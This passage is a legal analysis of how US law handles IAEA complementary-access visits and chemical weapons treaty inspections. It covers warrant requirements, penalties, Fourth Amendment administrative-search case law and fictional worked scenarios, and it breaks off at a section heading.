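A company's right to refuse inspectors entry does not excuse it from keeping records and submitting reports. Section 8141 makes it a separate offence to wilfully fail to keep required records, submit required reports or let the government see records as the regulations provide. If the IAEA questions something in the US declaration, BIS writes to the company, which normally has 15 days to send the information needed to resolve the question. A company that wilfully ignores the letter breaks the law, even if no judge has ordered it to respond.

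### Penalties

Under section 8142, the civil penalty for obstructing access is at most $25,000 per violation, and each day of obstruction counts as a separate violation. Reporting and record-keeping offences carry the same maximum but are not counted by the day. The Commerce Department's rules still list $25,000 (*Enforcement*, 2008, eCFR), but a separate regulation adjusts the maximum for inflation, and it is now $39,106 (*Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, eCFR).

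That figure took effect in January 2025 and did not rise in 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled that year's increases in a memorandum, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The increases are calculated from consumer prices in October of the previous year, and a lapse in government funding had prevented statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025 (Department of Labor, 2026).

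Because each day of obstruction counts separately, the penalty is serious for a small manufacturer. Ten days could cost $391,060. But a whole year would cost at most about $14 million, which a very large company could afford if it badly wanted to keep inspectors out. The judge who sets the amount must consider the company's ability to pay, its past violations, how much it was to blame and whether it has an internal compliance programme.

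Civil penalties are also slow, and the process could end many months after the missed inspection. BIS first tells the company by letter that it intends to bring charges, which gives the company a chance to settle. If they do not settle, BIS can issue a formal notice, and the company can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The department then has 60 days to change the judge's decision before it becomes final, and the company has 30 days after that to appeal to a federal court.

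The Act has stronger remedies for a determined refusal. Anyone who commits one of these offences can face up to five years in prison, a criminal fine, or both, with or without a civil penalty. Under section 8143 of the U.S. Code, the government can also ask a federal district court to stop the obstruction or order a company to comply with the Act or the protocol. A company that defied the order would risk being held in contempt. The power to seek such an order is probably of little use before a warrant exists, because until then the owner has no duty to admit the inspectors.

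### A refusal from start to finish

Suppose Marlow Rotor, a fictional company in Ohio, makes centrifuge rotor tubes and has no NRC licence. It has reported exporting 400 tubes to a customer, and BIS has passed the figure on for the US declaration. The customer's government tells the IAEA that 520 tubes arrived.

The IAEA first asks the US government to explain the difference. BIS writes to Marlow, which replies within the 15 days. Marlow says someone made a typing error but sends no shipping documents. The IAEA is not satisfied, and at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday it asks to visit the factory the next morning.

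The time limits in the timetable below come from the regulations and the protocol. The times when BIS sends its notice, Marlow refuses and the judge signs are invented.

| Time | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The IAEA sends the US government a written request | At least 24 hours before the team arrives |
| 10 a.m. | BIS sends Marlow the notice and asks for its consent | As soon as possible after the request |
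| Noon | Marlow refuses and gives no reason | Four hours from receiving the notice, so 2 p.m. |
| Afternoon | Government lawyers complete the affidavit and take it to a magistrate judge | None |
| 7 p.m. | The judge issues the warrant | "Promptly" |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The IAEA team and US officials arrive with credentials and the warrant | 24 hours after the request |
| 9 to 10 a.m. | Marlow briefs the visitors on safety and the layout of the site | One hour at most |
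| 10 a.m. | The inspection begins | Ordinary business hours where possible |

The affidavit in this case can rely on probable cause, because the gap of 120 tubes is specific evidence that Marlow's report was wrong. Marlow's production and shipping records should show which number is right. The affidavit lists those records, the production floor and the warehouse.

Marlow breaks no law by refusing entry on Tuesday if it opens its gate on Wednesday morning. The inspectors can look around the listed areas, examine the records and use radiation detectors. They cannot wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium unless the president has first reported to Congress that such sampling may go ahead.

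From Wednesday onwards, Marlow commits an offence if it keeps the gate locked. The Commerce Department is responsible for carrying out the warrant, and it can call on the Attorney General, whose department includes the US Marshals. The US Act's access provisions, unlike those of the British Act of 2000, contain no express rule about using force.

Twenty-four hours is enough time only if the government works quickly. If Marlow had not replied, BIS would have had to wait until 2 p.m. to apply for a warrant, leaving 19 hours, including a night. Because of the earlier exchange of letters, officials have known about the 120 tubes for more than two weeks and can draft most of the affidavit before the IAEA asks for access. The IAEA may skip that exchange if it believes delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and the government would then have to prepare the whole affidavit after the request.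 The United States has told the IAEA that it foresees no circumstances in which skipping the exchange would be necessary on American territory.

A late warrant would give Marlow some time, but the United States would not automatically break its promise, because Marlow makes equipment and the government may try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. BIS could ask the owner of a neighbouring property for access, or offer the inspectors documents while it waited for the judge's decision.

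The IAEA must tell the US government what its inspectors did within 60 days of the visit, and must report its conclusion about the missing tubes within 30 days of reaching it. BIS forwards the final report to Marlow, which can send comments for the government to consider when it replies to the IAEA.

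## What inspections does the US Constitution allow without an owner's consent?

The 2006 US statute lets an owner turn IAEA inspectors away until a judge issues a warrant. Congress chose that procedure because the Fourth Amendment limits what officials can search without consent. The Supreme Court explained how this limit applies to inspections in eight main cases between 1967 and 2015, involving places such as a flat, a plumbing business and a motel. None of the cases concerned a nuclear site, so applying them to a reactor or a uranium mine requires some inference.

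### Why the Fourth Amendment covers a warehouse

The Fourth Amendment, in force since 1791, prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, supported by a sworn statement, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize.

The Fourth Amendment lists "persons, houses, papers, and effects" and does not mention business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the amendment covers them too because of its history. Before the Revolution, British officials in the American colonies used general warrants to search for smuggled goods wherever they liked, and merchants especially resented these searches.

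For a long time it was less clear whether the amendment restrained inspectors as well as police. In *Frank v. Maryland* (1959), the Court voted five to four to uphold the conviction of a Baltimore man who had refused to let a health inspector in without a warrant. The majority thought such visits barely touched the interests the amendment protects, because the inspector was not looking for evidence of a crime.

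The U.S. Supreme Court reversed course eight years later in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). On a routine annual visit, a San Francisco housing inspector heard that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor of a building whose permit allegedly did not allow anyone to live there. Camara refused entry three times because the inspectors had no warrant, and the city charged him with an offence that carried up to six months in jail. The Court held that the city could not convict him for refusing. Without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far the inspector may go or whether the inspector has any authority. An occupant could challenge the visit only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

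Camara also argued that the city needed evidence of a violation in his own home before it could get a warrant, but the Court disagreed. Nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, so a city that needed evidence first would miss much of it. The Court gave probable cause a looser meaning for inspections. A judge may issue a warrant if the city has reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect and the building meets them. The standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. The "reasonable general administrative plan" in the 2006 Act comes from this part of the decision.

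The Court applied the rule to businesses the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). The owner of a locked warehouse had received a suspended $100 fine for refusing a fire inspector during a citywide round of visits. The Court overturned his conviction and held that officials can compel entry to the non-public parts of a business only through a warrant procedure. It compared inspections with subpoenas, or formal demands for documents. A company can ask a judge to review a subpoena before suffering any penalty, and the Court saw no reason to give less protection against physical entry. It put off ruling on licensing programmes that require inspections.

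Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, thought the new warrants would be worthless because judges would approve them automatically. He also doubted that most people would consent to inspections. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, occupants refused entry on 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, or about one in six. In San Francisco, where the law required people to let inspectors in, there were fewer than ten refusals in a year. The figures suggest that people refuse more often when they know they can, though these were mostly homes, and a company that deals with regulators every month may be more willing to cooperate.

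### Liquor and guns

The exception for closely regulated industries began with *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a case about a New York caterer. A federal tax agent who was a guest at a party on the caterer's premises noticed a possible violation of the liquor tax laws. Agents returned during another party and asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. When he refused, they broke the lock and took bottles.

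The Court accepted that Congress had broad power to set its own inspection rules for the liquor trade, which governments had supervised since before the amendment existed. An English law of 1660 let officials enter brewing houses on demand. But Congress had made refusal an offence with a $500 penalty and had not authorised agents to break in, so the agents had no right to force the lock. If an inspection statute does not mention force, officials without a warrant may have only the penalty to rely on.

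In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court extended the exception to firearms. A Treasury agent and a policeman visited a pawnbroker who was federally licensed to sell sporting weapons, and asked him to open his gun storeroom. When he asked whether they had a warrant, they showed him the statute instead, and he unlocked the door. They found two sawn-off rifles that his licence did not cover.

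The Court upheld the search even though guns had been regulated for a much shorter time than liquor. It reasoned that inspections had to be unannounced, and perhaps frequent, to deter illegal sales, and that a dealer who accepted a federal licence knew to expect them. The statute also limited inspectors to business hours and to the dealer's records, guns and ammunition. On these facts, the search was lawful because a valid statute authorised it, whether or not the pawnbroker had really consented.

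### The plumber who asked for a warrant

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave federal inspectors a similar power over workplaces across the country. On 11 September 1975, an inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the agency's selection process had picked the firm. Barlow refused to let the inspector into the working areas without a warrant, and refused again when the government obtained a court order.

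The Court ruled for him in *Barlow's* by five votes to three. Liquor and firearms were exceptions because anyone entering those trades would know about their long tradition of close supervision. The government pointed out that federal law already set minimum wages and maximum hours for some employers, but the Court did not think this had prepared every American business for detailed safety inspections.

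The decision also set out the two grounds for a warrant that Congress later wrote into the 2006 Act. The Court's example of a neutral plan was one based on how many employees work in each industry across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of the area. Merely claiming to have a plan is unlikely to be enough. The government's application to inspect Barlow's firm said the visit was part of an inspection programme, but the Court noted that the application neither described the programme nor explained why the firm fell within it.

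Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the dissenters, argued that the Constitution requires probable cause for every warrant and that a routine inspection has none in the usual sense. He would have asked only whether the inspections were reasonable, and he thought they were. Barlow's victory was also limited, because the government could return with a warrant that did not have to be based on anything he had done.

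### Mines and junkyards

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the exception in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), after the president of a Wisconsin quarrying company stopped a federal safety inspection because the inspector had no warrant. The Court upheld the mine safety law that authorised the visit. The law fixed how often inspectors must come and which standards they would apply, so owners knew what to expect. It also forbade forced entry. If an owner refused, the government had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could object there. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, concludes from the case that Congress can allow inspections without warrants if its programme makes the federal presence predictable and leaves inspectors little discretion, but not if it authorises inspections without setting procedures.

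The Court turned this reasoning into a test in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers had visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts. He had neither the licence nor the records that state law required. The officers checked the identification numbers on vehicles and parts and found that some of the items were stolen. Burger argued that the inspection law was just a way for police to look for stolen property without a warrant.

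The Court held that car dismantling was closely regulated, even though New York's rules for it were fairly new, because it was a branch of the old and heavily supervised trade in second-hand goods. In such an industry, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

- the government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to further the scheme
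- the inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

New York's law satisfied the last condition because owners could tell from it that inspections would happen, who could carry them out and what they would cover. The Court also held that police may carry out such inspections, and that officers on a properly administrative inspection may use evidence they find of other crimes.

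### The motel registers

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Motel owners sued, and the Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4.

An owner must have a chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized for refusing. The Court did not require a review before every inspection, since most owners consent, and it described ways to provide one with little burden. For example, an officer could issue a subpoena and guard the register if there was reason to think the owner would alter it before a hearing. Police could also get a warrant *ex parte*, as the 2006 Act allows for IAEA visits, so *Patel* firmly supports that procedure.

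The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court answered that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It found that hotels posed no comparable danger and that the rules for them, such as holding a business licence and collecting taxes, resembled those for many other businesses. The city would have lost even if hotels were closely regulated, because its rule did not limit which hotels police could inspect or how often.

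Little's *Opinion analysis*, a SCOTUSblog commentary, reads *Patel* as restricting the earlier doctrine. Lower courts had given inspectors more leeway. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, notes that several federal appeals courts have applied the exception to food and drug inspections, which are not among the four industries listed in *Patel*. So the decision discourages courts from expanding the exception casually, but its list may not be exhaustive.

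### Why a treaty cannot override these limits

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but the Supreme Court has rejected the kind of argument that would let the Additional Protocol authorise entry on that basis alone. The case, *Reid v. Covert* (1957), concerned Clarice Covert, who had killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England. An agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try such cases, and one convicted her without a jury. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try her, despite the agreement.

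Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the restraints of the Constitution. Otherwise the president and the Senate could change the Constitution by treaty, without going through the amendment process. Only three other justices joined his opinion, and two more agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so the passage did not have a majority. But the Court treated it as settled law in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protests outside embassies.

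Even if the United States had promised the IAEA entry without warrants, an American court could therefore still protect an owner who refused. The United States would still owe the IAEA that access, because a state normally cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. So a judge who refused a warrant for a nuclear site or uranium mine, where the protocol requires access and not just a reasonable effort to provide it, could put the government in breach of the protocol.

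The government could also argue that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to IAEA inspectors. The amendment restrains the government and does not normally cover searches by private people acting on their own, and the inspectors do not work for the United States. But an outsider's search counts as a government search if the government is sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railway companies, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require, because the government had encouraged the testing and wanted access to the results.

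The government plays a much larger part in an IAEA visit. It authorises the visit, notifies the owner, sends officials along and can prosecute an owner who defies a warrant. A court would almost certainly treat the search as the government's own, because otherwise officials could avoid the Fourth Amendment by inviting a foreign body to search for them. The Justice Department applied the same amendment in a 1996 opinion on inspections under the chemical weapons treaty.

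### Is the nuclear industry closely regulated?

Nuclear power would probably qualify too, although it was not among the four industries that the Court named in *Patel*. In *Dewey*, the Court mentioned it as an example of a new industry so dangerous that it would be absurd to rule out warrantless inspections merely because its regulation was recent. That remark does not bind later courts, because the Court did not need it to decide a case about quarries. But in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld random drug tests at a Nebraska nuclear plant, partly because the government regulated the industry so heavily.

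The history also helps the government. Private companies could not run reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and they have needed a federal licence ever since, so none has entered the business expecting to be free of federal oversight. A reactor is plainly more dangerous to the public than a junkyard, and the NRC's rules are specific to nuclear work, unlike the general business rules that were not enough to make hotels a closely regulated industry.

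The argument is much weaker for the maker of centrifuge rotor tubes. That company may need export licences and must report to the Commerce Department, but many manufacturers of sensitive goods have similar duties. It keeps no nuclear material and has no resident inspector. A court that followed *Barlow's* would probably treat it as an ordinary factory, whose owner can insist on a warrant.

Uranium mines fall between the two. Mining is on the Court's list, and *Dewey* upheld a law that lets safety inspectors enter mines without a warrant. But the exception depends on a statute that authorises and limits the particular inspection, and IAEA inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear activity are not enforcing mine safety rules. The statute that admits IAEA inspectors requires consent or a warrant to visit a mine. Congress has therefore given mine owners a protection that the Constitution might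 not have required.

### Does a nuclear licence amount to consent?

NRC rules require licensees to admit IAEA inspectors, so the government could argue that a power company consented when it accepted its licence. In *Barlow's*, the Court repeated an earlier remark that an owner in a regulated industry "in effect consents" to the restrictions on it. But in *Biswell*, where the owner had a licence and opened the door himself, the Court relied on the statute's authority, not his consent.

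The government is safer relying on the reasoning in *Biswell* than on consent. If accepting a licence were always consent, Congress could require a licence for any business and make its owner give up the Fourth Amendment's protection to get one. A licence condition is better understood as notice to the operator of who may inspect and for what purpose. That notice helps the inspection programme pass the *Burger* test, but it probably cannot make an otherwise unreasonable inspection lawful.

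The NRC's power to suspend a licence has a similar limit. *Camara* prevents the government from punishing someone for refusing an unconstitutional search, so the NRC can safely suspend a licence over a refused inspection only if the inspection was lawful. The operator can ask for a hearing, and one held before the suspension took effect would probably meet *Patel*'s requirement of review before punishment.

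### Access at two hours' notice

Under the 2006 Act, whether officials can enter at two hours' notice without consent or a warrant depends on the Fourth Amendment. Applying the *Burger* test to a licensed reactor shows how secure this power is.

The government has a substantial interest in keeping track of nuclear material and in persuading other countries to accept the same visits. It is harder to prove that inspecting without a warrant is necessary. A court would understand the risk that an operator might clear out a room during a delay. But since the government expects these visits mainly to improve inspections abroad, an operator could ask why inspectors can't wait for a warrant. The government's best reply is that it can hardly ask other countries to admit inspectors within two hours if it gives American operators a day.

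The Act itself sets no limits on visits at two hours' notice beyond those in the Constitution, so whether the programme is an adequate substitute for a warrant depends on the protocol and the NRC's rules. These restrict the visits fairly tightly, allowing them only at a site where inspectors are already working and listing what the inspectors may do, but they do not limit how often inspectors can come. A court would probably accept this for the working parts of a reactor or fuel plant, but it might not for an office or workshop on the same site that belongs to another company with no nuclear licence.

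If the exception does not apply, the government has other options. Judges can consider applications by telephone, so getting a warrant within two hours is possible, if difficult. Officials might also guard or seal a room until a judge decides, as the Court suggested in *Patel* for a hotel register. This would delay the inspectors but keep the room unchanged. An emergency, such as someone carrying equipment out of the back door, would justify immediate entry without a warrant.

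Even where the exception applies, officials may lack the power to force their way in. The Act does not authorise them to break locks on a two-hour visit, and in *Colonnade* the Court would not read that power into a statute that instead penalised owners for refusing entry. An operator who kept a door shut might be prosecuted afterwards, but that would not get the inspectors in during the visit.

### Can a neutral plan avoid being systematic?

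Without specific evidence against a site, the government can get a warrant only if it has a neutral plan for choosing sites. American courts worry that officials who choose freely will single out particular owners. Yet Article 4 of the Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", because the governments that negotiated it worried that the IAEA would add a second round of routine inspections to the ones it already carried out.

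The government has to satisfy both rules in the same affidavit. A plan to visit every large uranium mine in turn would be neutral, but it would also look much like systematic verification, so a lawyer who described it to a judge might be admitting a breach of the protocol.

The IAEA may visit mines and buildings on nuclear sites selectively to look for undeclared activity, and for these places one selection can satisfy both rules. If there were 30 declared mines and the IAEA drew three by lot each year, nobody could complain of being singled out, and 27 mines would receive no visit that year.

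American courts have accepted similar methods for workplace safety inspections. A Justice Department brief describes one court that approved a warrant based on "random, nonarbitrary selection" and another that approved a plan aimed at manufacturers with high injury rates. Article 4 restricts mechanistic checks of declared information. A lottery might count as mechanistic, but these visits would look for things that nobody had declared. The IAEA could also give some mines a higher chance of selection, for example because satellite images showed new buildings, as long as it set the criteria before looking at the names.

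The plan would have to select equipment makers, such as the rotor-tube factory, by whether the IAEA had a question about them, because a lottery would eventually send inspectors to a company about which the IAEA had no question. The plan might treat companies alike by calling for a visit to every equipment maker whose written answer had not resolved an IAEA question within a fixed time.

The IAEA decides which questions to ask and whether an answer is good enough. A judge might reasonably see this as the kind of discretion that a neutral plan is meant to remove. The judge might also want to know how a question arose, but the IAEA may have received its information in confidence from another government.

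Judges have disagreed about how closely to examine a selection plan. Another Justice Department brief describes a workplace-safety case in which an appeals court refused to allow a broad inquiry because it thought this would invite misuse of the warrant process. Judge Elbert Tuttle dissented, arguing that a plan could look neutral without being neutral in its development or operation. A plan based on IAEA questions could well satisfy the majority, but under Tuttle's approach the government might need records that the IAEA would not release.

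So one selection can probably satisfy both rules for a factory too, but the argument is fragile. The government would do better to rely on specific evidence when it has any, such as the 120 missing tubes in the Marlow Rotor example.

### A Texas judge refuses an immigration warrant

Judges will not accept every search that the government labels administrative. On 7 May 2025, for example, the government asked a federal court in southern Texas for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business and seize people who were in the country unlawfully. It also wanted to investigate whether the business made a practice of employing them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused on 27 May, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

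The government had a precedent in *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), in which a federal appeals court in Washington allowed an administrative warrant for an immigration raid on a restaurant. But at the time, employers faced no penalty for hiring unauthorised workers. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Edison concluded that a search like this one had become "inherently criminal". The government therefore needed a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

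Edison gave two other reasons. The application was far too broad, since it would have let agents search anywhere in the business for anyone they suspected. He also held that an administrative warrant cannot authorise officials to search for and seize people. The government then filed a similar application, which he rejected on 9 June.

An owner facing an IAEA visit could rely on the first reason. The 2006 Act makes it a crime to wilfully withhold required reports, and the evidence that justifies a warrant may also suggest that someone committed that crime. If Marlow Rotor had deliberately under-reported its exports, the shipping records that inspectors checked would be evidence against it.

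This argument should usually fail. San Francisco enforced its housing code through the criminal courts, and the Supreme Court still allowed administrative warrants in *Camara*. In *Burger*, the Court accepted an inspection scheme even though police carried out the inspection and found stolen cars. The Texas magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts and cannot override those cases. An IAEA warrant is also much narrower than the one Edison refused, because it lists the areas and documents to examine and authorises no arrests.

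The risk would be greater if American officials used a visit to build a prosecution. A judge who suspected this could insist on a criminal warrant, and the 120 missing tubes might not be enough to get one, since the discrepancy could be a typing error, which is not a crime. A criminal warrant also might not admit the IAEA's inspectors. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), which concerned journalists who accompanied police into a home, the Supreme Court held that officers may not bring outsiders along unless the outsiders help carry out the warrant.

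## How does US law treat inspections demanded by another country under the chemical weapons treaty?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which does for chemicals roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material. They carry out routine inspections of plants that governments have declared, and challenge inspections, which a member state can demand at any location in another member state it suspects of breaking the treaty. If an American owner refuses entry, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection but a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection.

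The treaty bound the United States from the day it entered into force, but the implementing act did not become law until 21 October 1998. For almost 18 months, the government had to give inspectors access to private plants without this statute to compel the owners. The United States avoided the same gap with the Additional Protocol by enacting the legislation before bringing the protocol into force.

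### How one country can demand an inspection in another

The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 includes substances that have served as weapons, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain less lethal ones that could help make them. Inspectors also visit some plants that make ordinary organic chemicals. John Yoo's 1998 law review article, *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, puts the number of American sites in this last group at more than 10,000, compared with perhaps a few dozen for Schedule 1.

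Yoo also cites an estimate that a laboratory of 1,600 square feet (about 150 square metres) could make 100 tons of chemical weapons in a year. A government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to declare such a laboratory, so inspectors needed a way to enter undeclared sites under the treaty.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The state demanding the inspection must explain what breach it suspects and why. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither state involved may take part in that decision.

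In the nuclear system, the IAEA decides whether it has a question that justifies a visit. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a hostile government can request a challenge inspection of an American site. That government's nationals cannot join the inspection team, but it may send an observer if the United States agrees.

### What the government has to show a judge

The warrant rules are in section 6725 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. As under the 2006 nuclear statute, the government must ask for consent before it seeks a warrant, and the judge normally hears only the government's side. A 1999 executive order lets the Commerce Department obtain and carry out warrants for the plants it regulates, and a later order did the same for nuclear visits.

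For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government's affidavit covers the points the statute requires. The affidavit must show that the treaty is in force, that the site must report data and is open to routine inspection, and that the OPCW chose the site by the treaty's procedures. It must also list the areas and documents to be searched and give the purpose and times of the visit.

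These procedures make it much easier than in the nuclear system to prove that an inspection follows a neutral plan. The OPCW picks Schedule 3 plants at random, for example with software that weights them by location and by the information the OPCW has about them. The government can tell the judge that the treaty required random selection, but random selection is hard to defend for many nuclear visits because the Additional Protocol limits systematic checks.

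The affidavit for most plants must also show that the site has had at most one routine inspection so far that year. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic plants, it must show that the visit would not take the national total above 20 for the year. The nuclear affidavit does not have to show that any such limits are met.

For a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant "based upon probable cause". It gives the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has broken or is breaking the 1998 Act. It also tells the judge which areas and records the inspectors want to see and what samples they want to take.

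A criminal warrant of this kind avoids the problem in *Wilson v. Layne*, in which the Supreme Court held that police violated the Fourth Amendment by bringing journalists into a home while executing a warrant. The 1998 Act requires the warrant to name the OPCW's inspectors, who carry out the search rather than watch it.

| | Routine chemical inspection | Challenge inspection | Nuclear complementary access |
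|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the site | OPCW | Another member state | IAEA |
| Can the owner refuse consent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warrant after a refusal | Administrative | Criminal | Administrative |
| Main thing the government must show | The site is declared and the OPCW followed the treaty's selection rules | Probable cause to believe that someone broke the Act | Specific evidence that required information is wrong or incomplete, or a neutral plan |
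| Entry without consent or a warrant | No provision in the warrant section | No provision in the warrant section | At two hours' notice or less, if the Constitution allows it |
| Longest prison term for obstructing an authorised visit | One year | One year | Five years |

The most important difference is in the evidence required. A discrepancy like the one in Marlow Rotor's export figures can support an administrative warrant for a nuclear visit, but might not by itself justify a challenge inspection of a chemical company.

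The 1998 Act also makes a declared plant harder to inspect when it is under suspicion. An administrative warrant would be enough to let inspectors into a plant they had drawn at random, but the government would need a criminal warrant if another country accused the same plant of making nerve gas. The stricter requirement reflects the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches for evidence of a crime most tightly. As a result, inspections demanded by another country, which are the treaty's strongest tool against cheating, are also the hardest to carry out when an American owner objects.

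As under the nuclear statute, withholding consent is lawful but wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is an offence. According to the U.S. Code, the 1998 Act sets civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a record-keeping offence and up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction. Congress later wrote the same $25,000 figure into the nuclear statute.

### The Justice Department's defence

On 10 September 1996, two years before Congress passed the Act, Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the treaty and an earlier bill before a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1996), he said most owners were expected to consent because the chemical industry supported the treaty. If an owner refused, the government would seek a warrant except in an emergency.

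Shiffrin argued that routine inspections easily met the Supreme Court's test for an administrative warrant. The OPCW would select plants by neutral criteria and inspect them only to check their declarations and their compliance with the treaty. Companies would expect inspections because they would have declared their plants. They also had less privacy than most businesses, since federal laws on air, water, waste and toxic substances already regulated them heavily.

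That last point is disputable. The Supreme Court has not included chemical manufacturing among its closely regulated industries, and most factories must obey some environmental laws. But the government did not need the point to win. An administrative warrant is available even for an ordinary business such as Bill Barlow's plumbing firm, and the neutral selection rules were enough to justify one.

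Challenge inspections were harder to defend. Shiffrin thought an administrative warrant would still be enough for a declared plant. But an undeclared site would probably not belong to a closely regulated industry, and no inspection plan would have selected it. The government might therefore need a criminal warrant, and sometimes it would lack the evidence to get one.

Congress went further than he had suggested. The final Act requires a criminal warrant whenever an owner refuses a challenge inspection, even at a declared plant.

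### The treaty's constitutional clause

Shiffrin told the senators that the United States could fail to get a warrant and still comply with the treaty. He relied on paragraph 41 of the rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which requires a state to give inspectors the greatest possible access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights or searches and seizures. The paragraph is in an annex, but the annexes are as binding as the main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

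Even with the clause, the government still has duties when a judge refuses a warrant. A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation by other means, and it may not use the clause to hide a breach of the treaty. Shiffrin's claim that the United States would remain in "full compliance" is therefore right only if the government offers the inspectors an alternative to the access they were refused.

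Suppose another country accuses Calder Paints, a fictional company with a warehouse in New Jersey, of storing nerve agent. Calder has never had to declare any chemicals, and it refuses to let the inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets these time limits, counted from the team's arrival at an American airport:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW sends the accusation and the location to the US government |
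| Within 12 hours of arrival | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours | The government brings the team to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours | The government gives the team access inside |

Even with the shortest notice, 12 hours, government lawyers can have five days to persuade either Calder or a judge. For Marlow Rotor they had 24 hours. If the plant is declared, they have at most 39 hours with the shortest notice, because the inspection team must reach the plant within 24 hours of arriving in the country and the briefing before access can last no more than three hours.

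While the inspectors wait outside Calder's warehouse, they can take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site. They can also check vehicles that leave, except private passenger cars. If a sample contained nerve agent and was taken lawfully, the judge might find probable cause, which the accusation alone did not establish.

If the samples were clean and the accusing country refused to share its intelligence, the judge would probably reject the application. The US government would then have to try to satisfy the inspectors in other ways, such as collecting delivery records from Calder's suppliers. The US would have met its obligations under the treaty even though no OPCW inspector had seen inside the warehouse.

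### Objection: the treaty allows searches without warrants

Critics had good reason to worry about early plans for carrying out the treaty. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton 1992), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended routine inspections without warrants at plants with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, which it proposed to treat as a closely regulated industry. It also advised against requiring warrants for challenge inspections of declared plants, because a judge who refused one could put the United States in breach of the treaty. Later bills mentioned warrants but made them optional.

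In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, another 1998 law review article, Ronald Rotunda argued that such searches would be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had struck down warrantless safety inspections in *Barlow's*, and chemical inspectors would have wider powers than safety inspectors. They could also search places that could not be considered closely regulated, such as a soap factory or a private garage. Rotunda added that exempting passenger cars made the searches harder to justify, since a violator could drive a chemical weapon out in one. In 1997 the Court had rejected compulsory drug tests for political candidates in Georgia, partly because drug users could easily evade them.

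The final statute addressed this objection. If an owner refuses a routine or challenge inspection, the government "shall first obtain" a warrant. For challenge inspections, the Act requires probable cause and a particular description of the place, which is the standard Rotunda had wanted for every search. The standard for routine inspections is lower, but they still require an administrative warrant, a type the Supreme Court has accepted since *Camara*.

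Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, expected that the government would usually fail to meet the standard for a warrant, and concluded that the Fourth Amendment made challenge inspections impractical. They were probably right about cases in which the accusing country has only a suspicion or withholds evidence to protect a spy. But the government needs a warrant only if the owner refuses the inspection. An innocent company that another government had publicly accused of making nerve gas would have strong commercial reasons to let the inspectors in.

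### Objection: foreign officials would hold American public power

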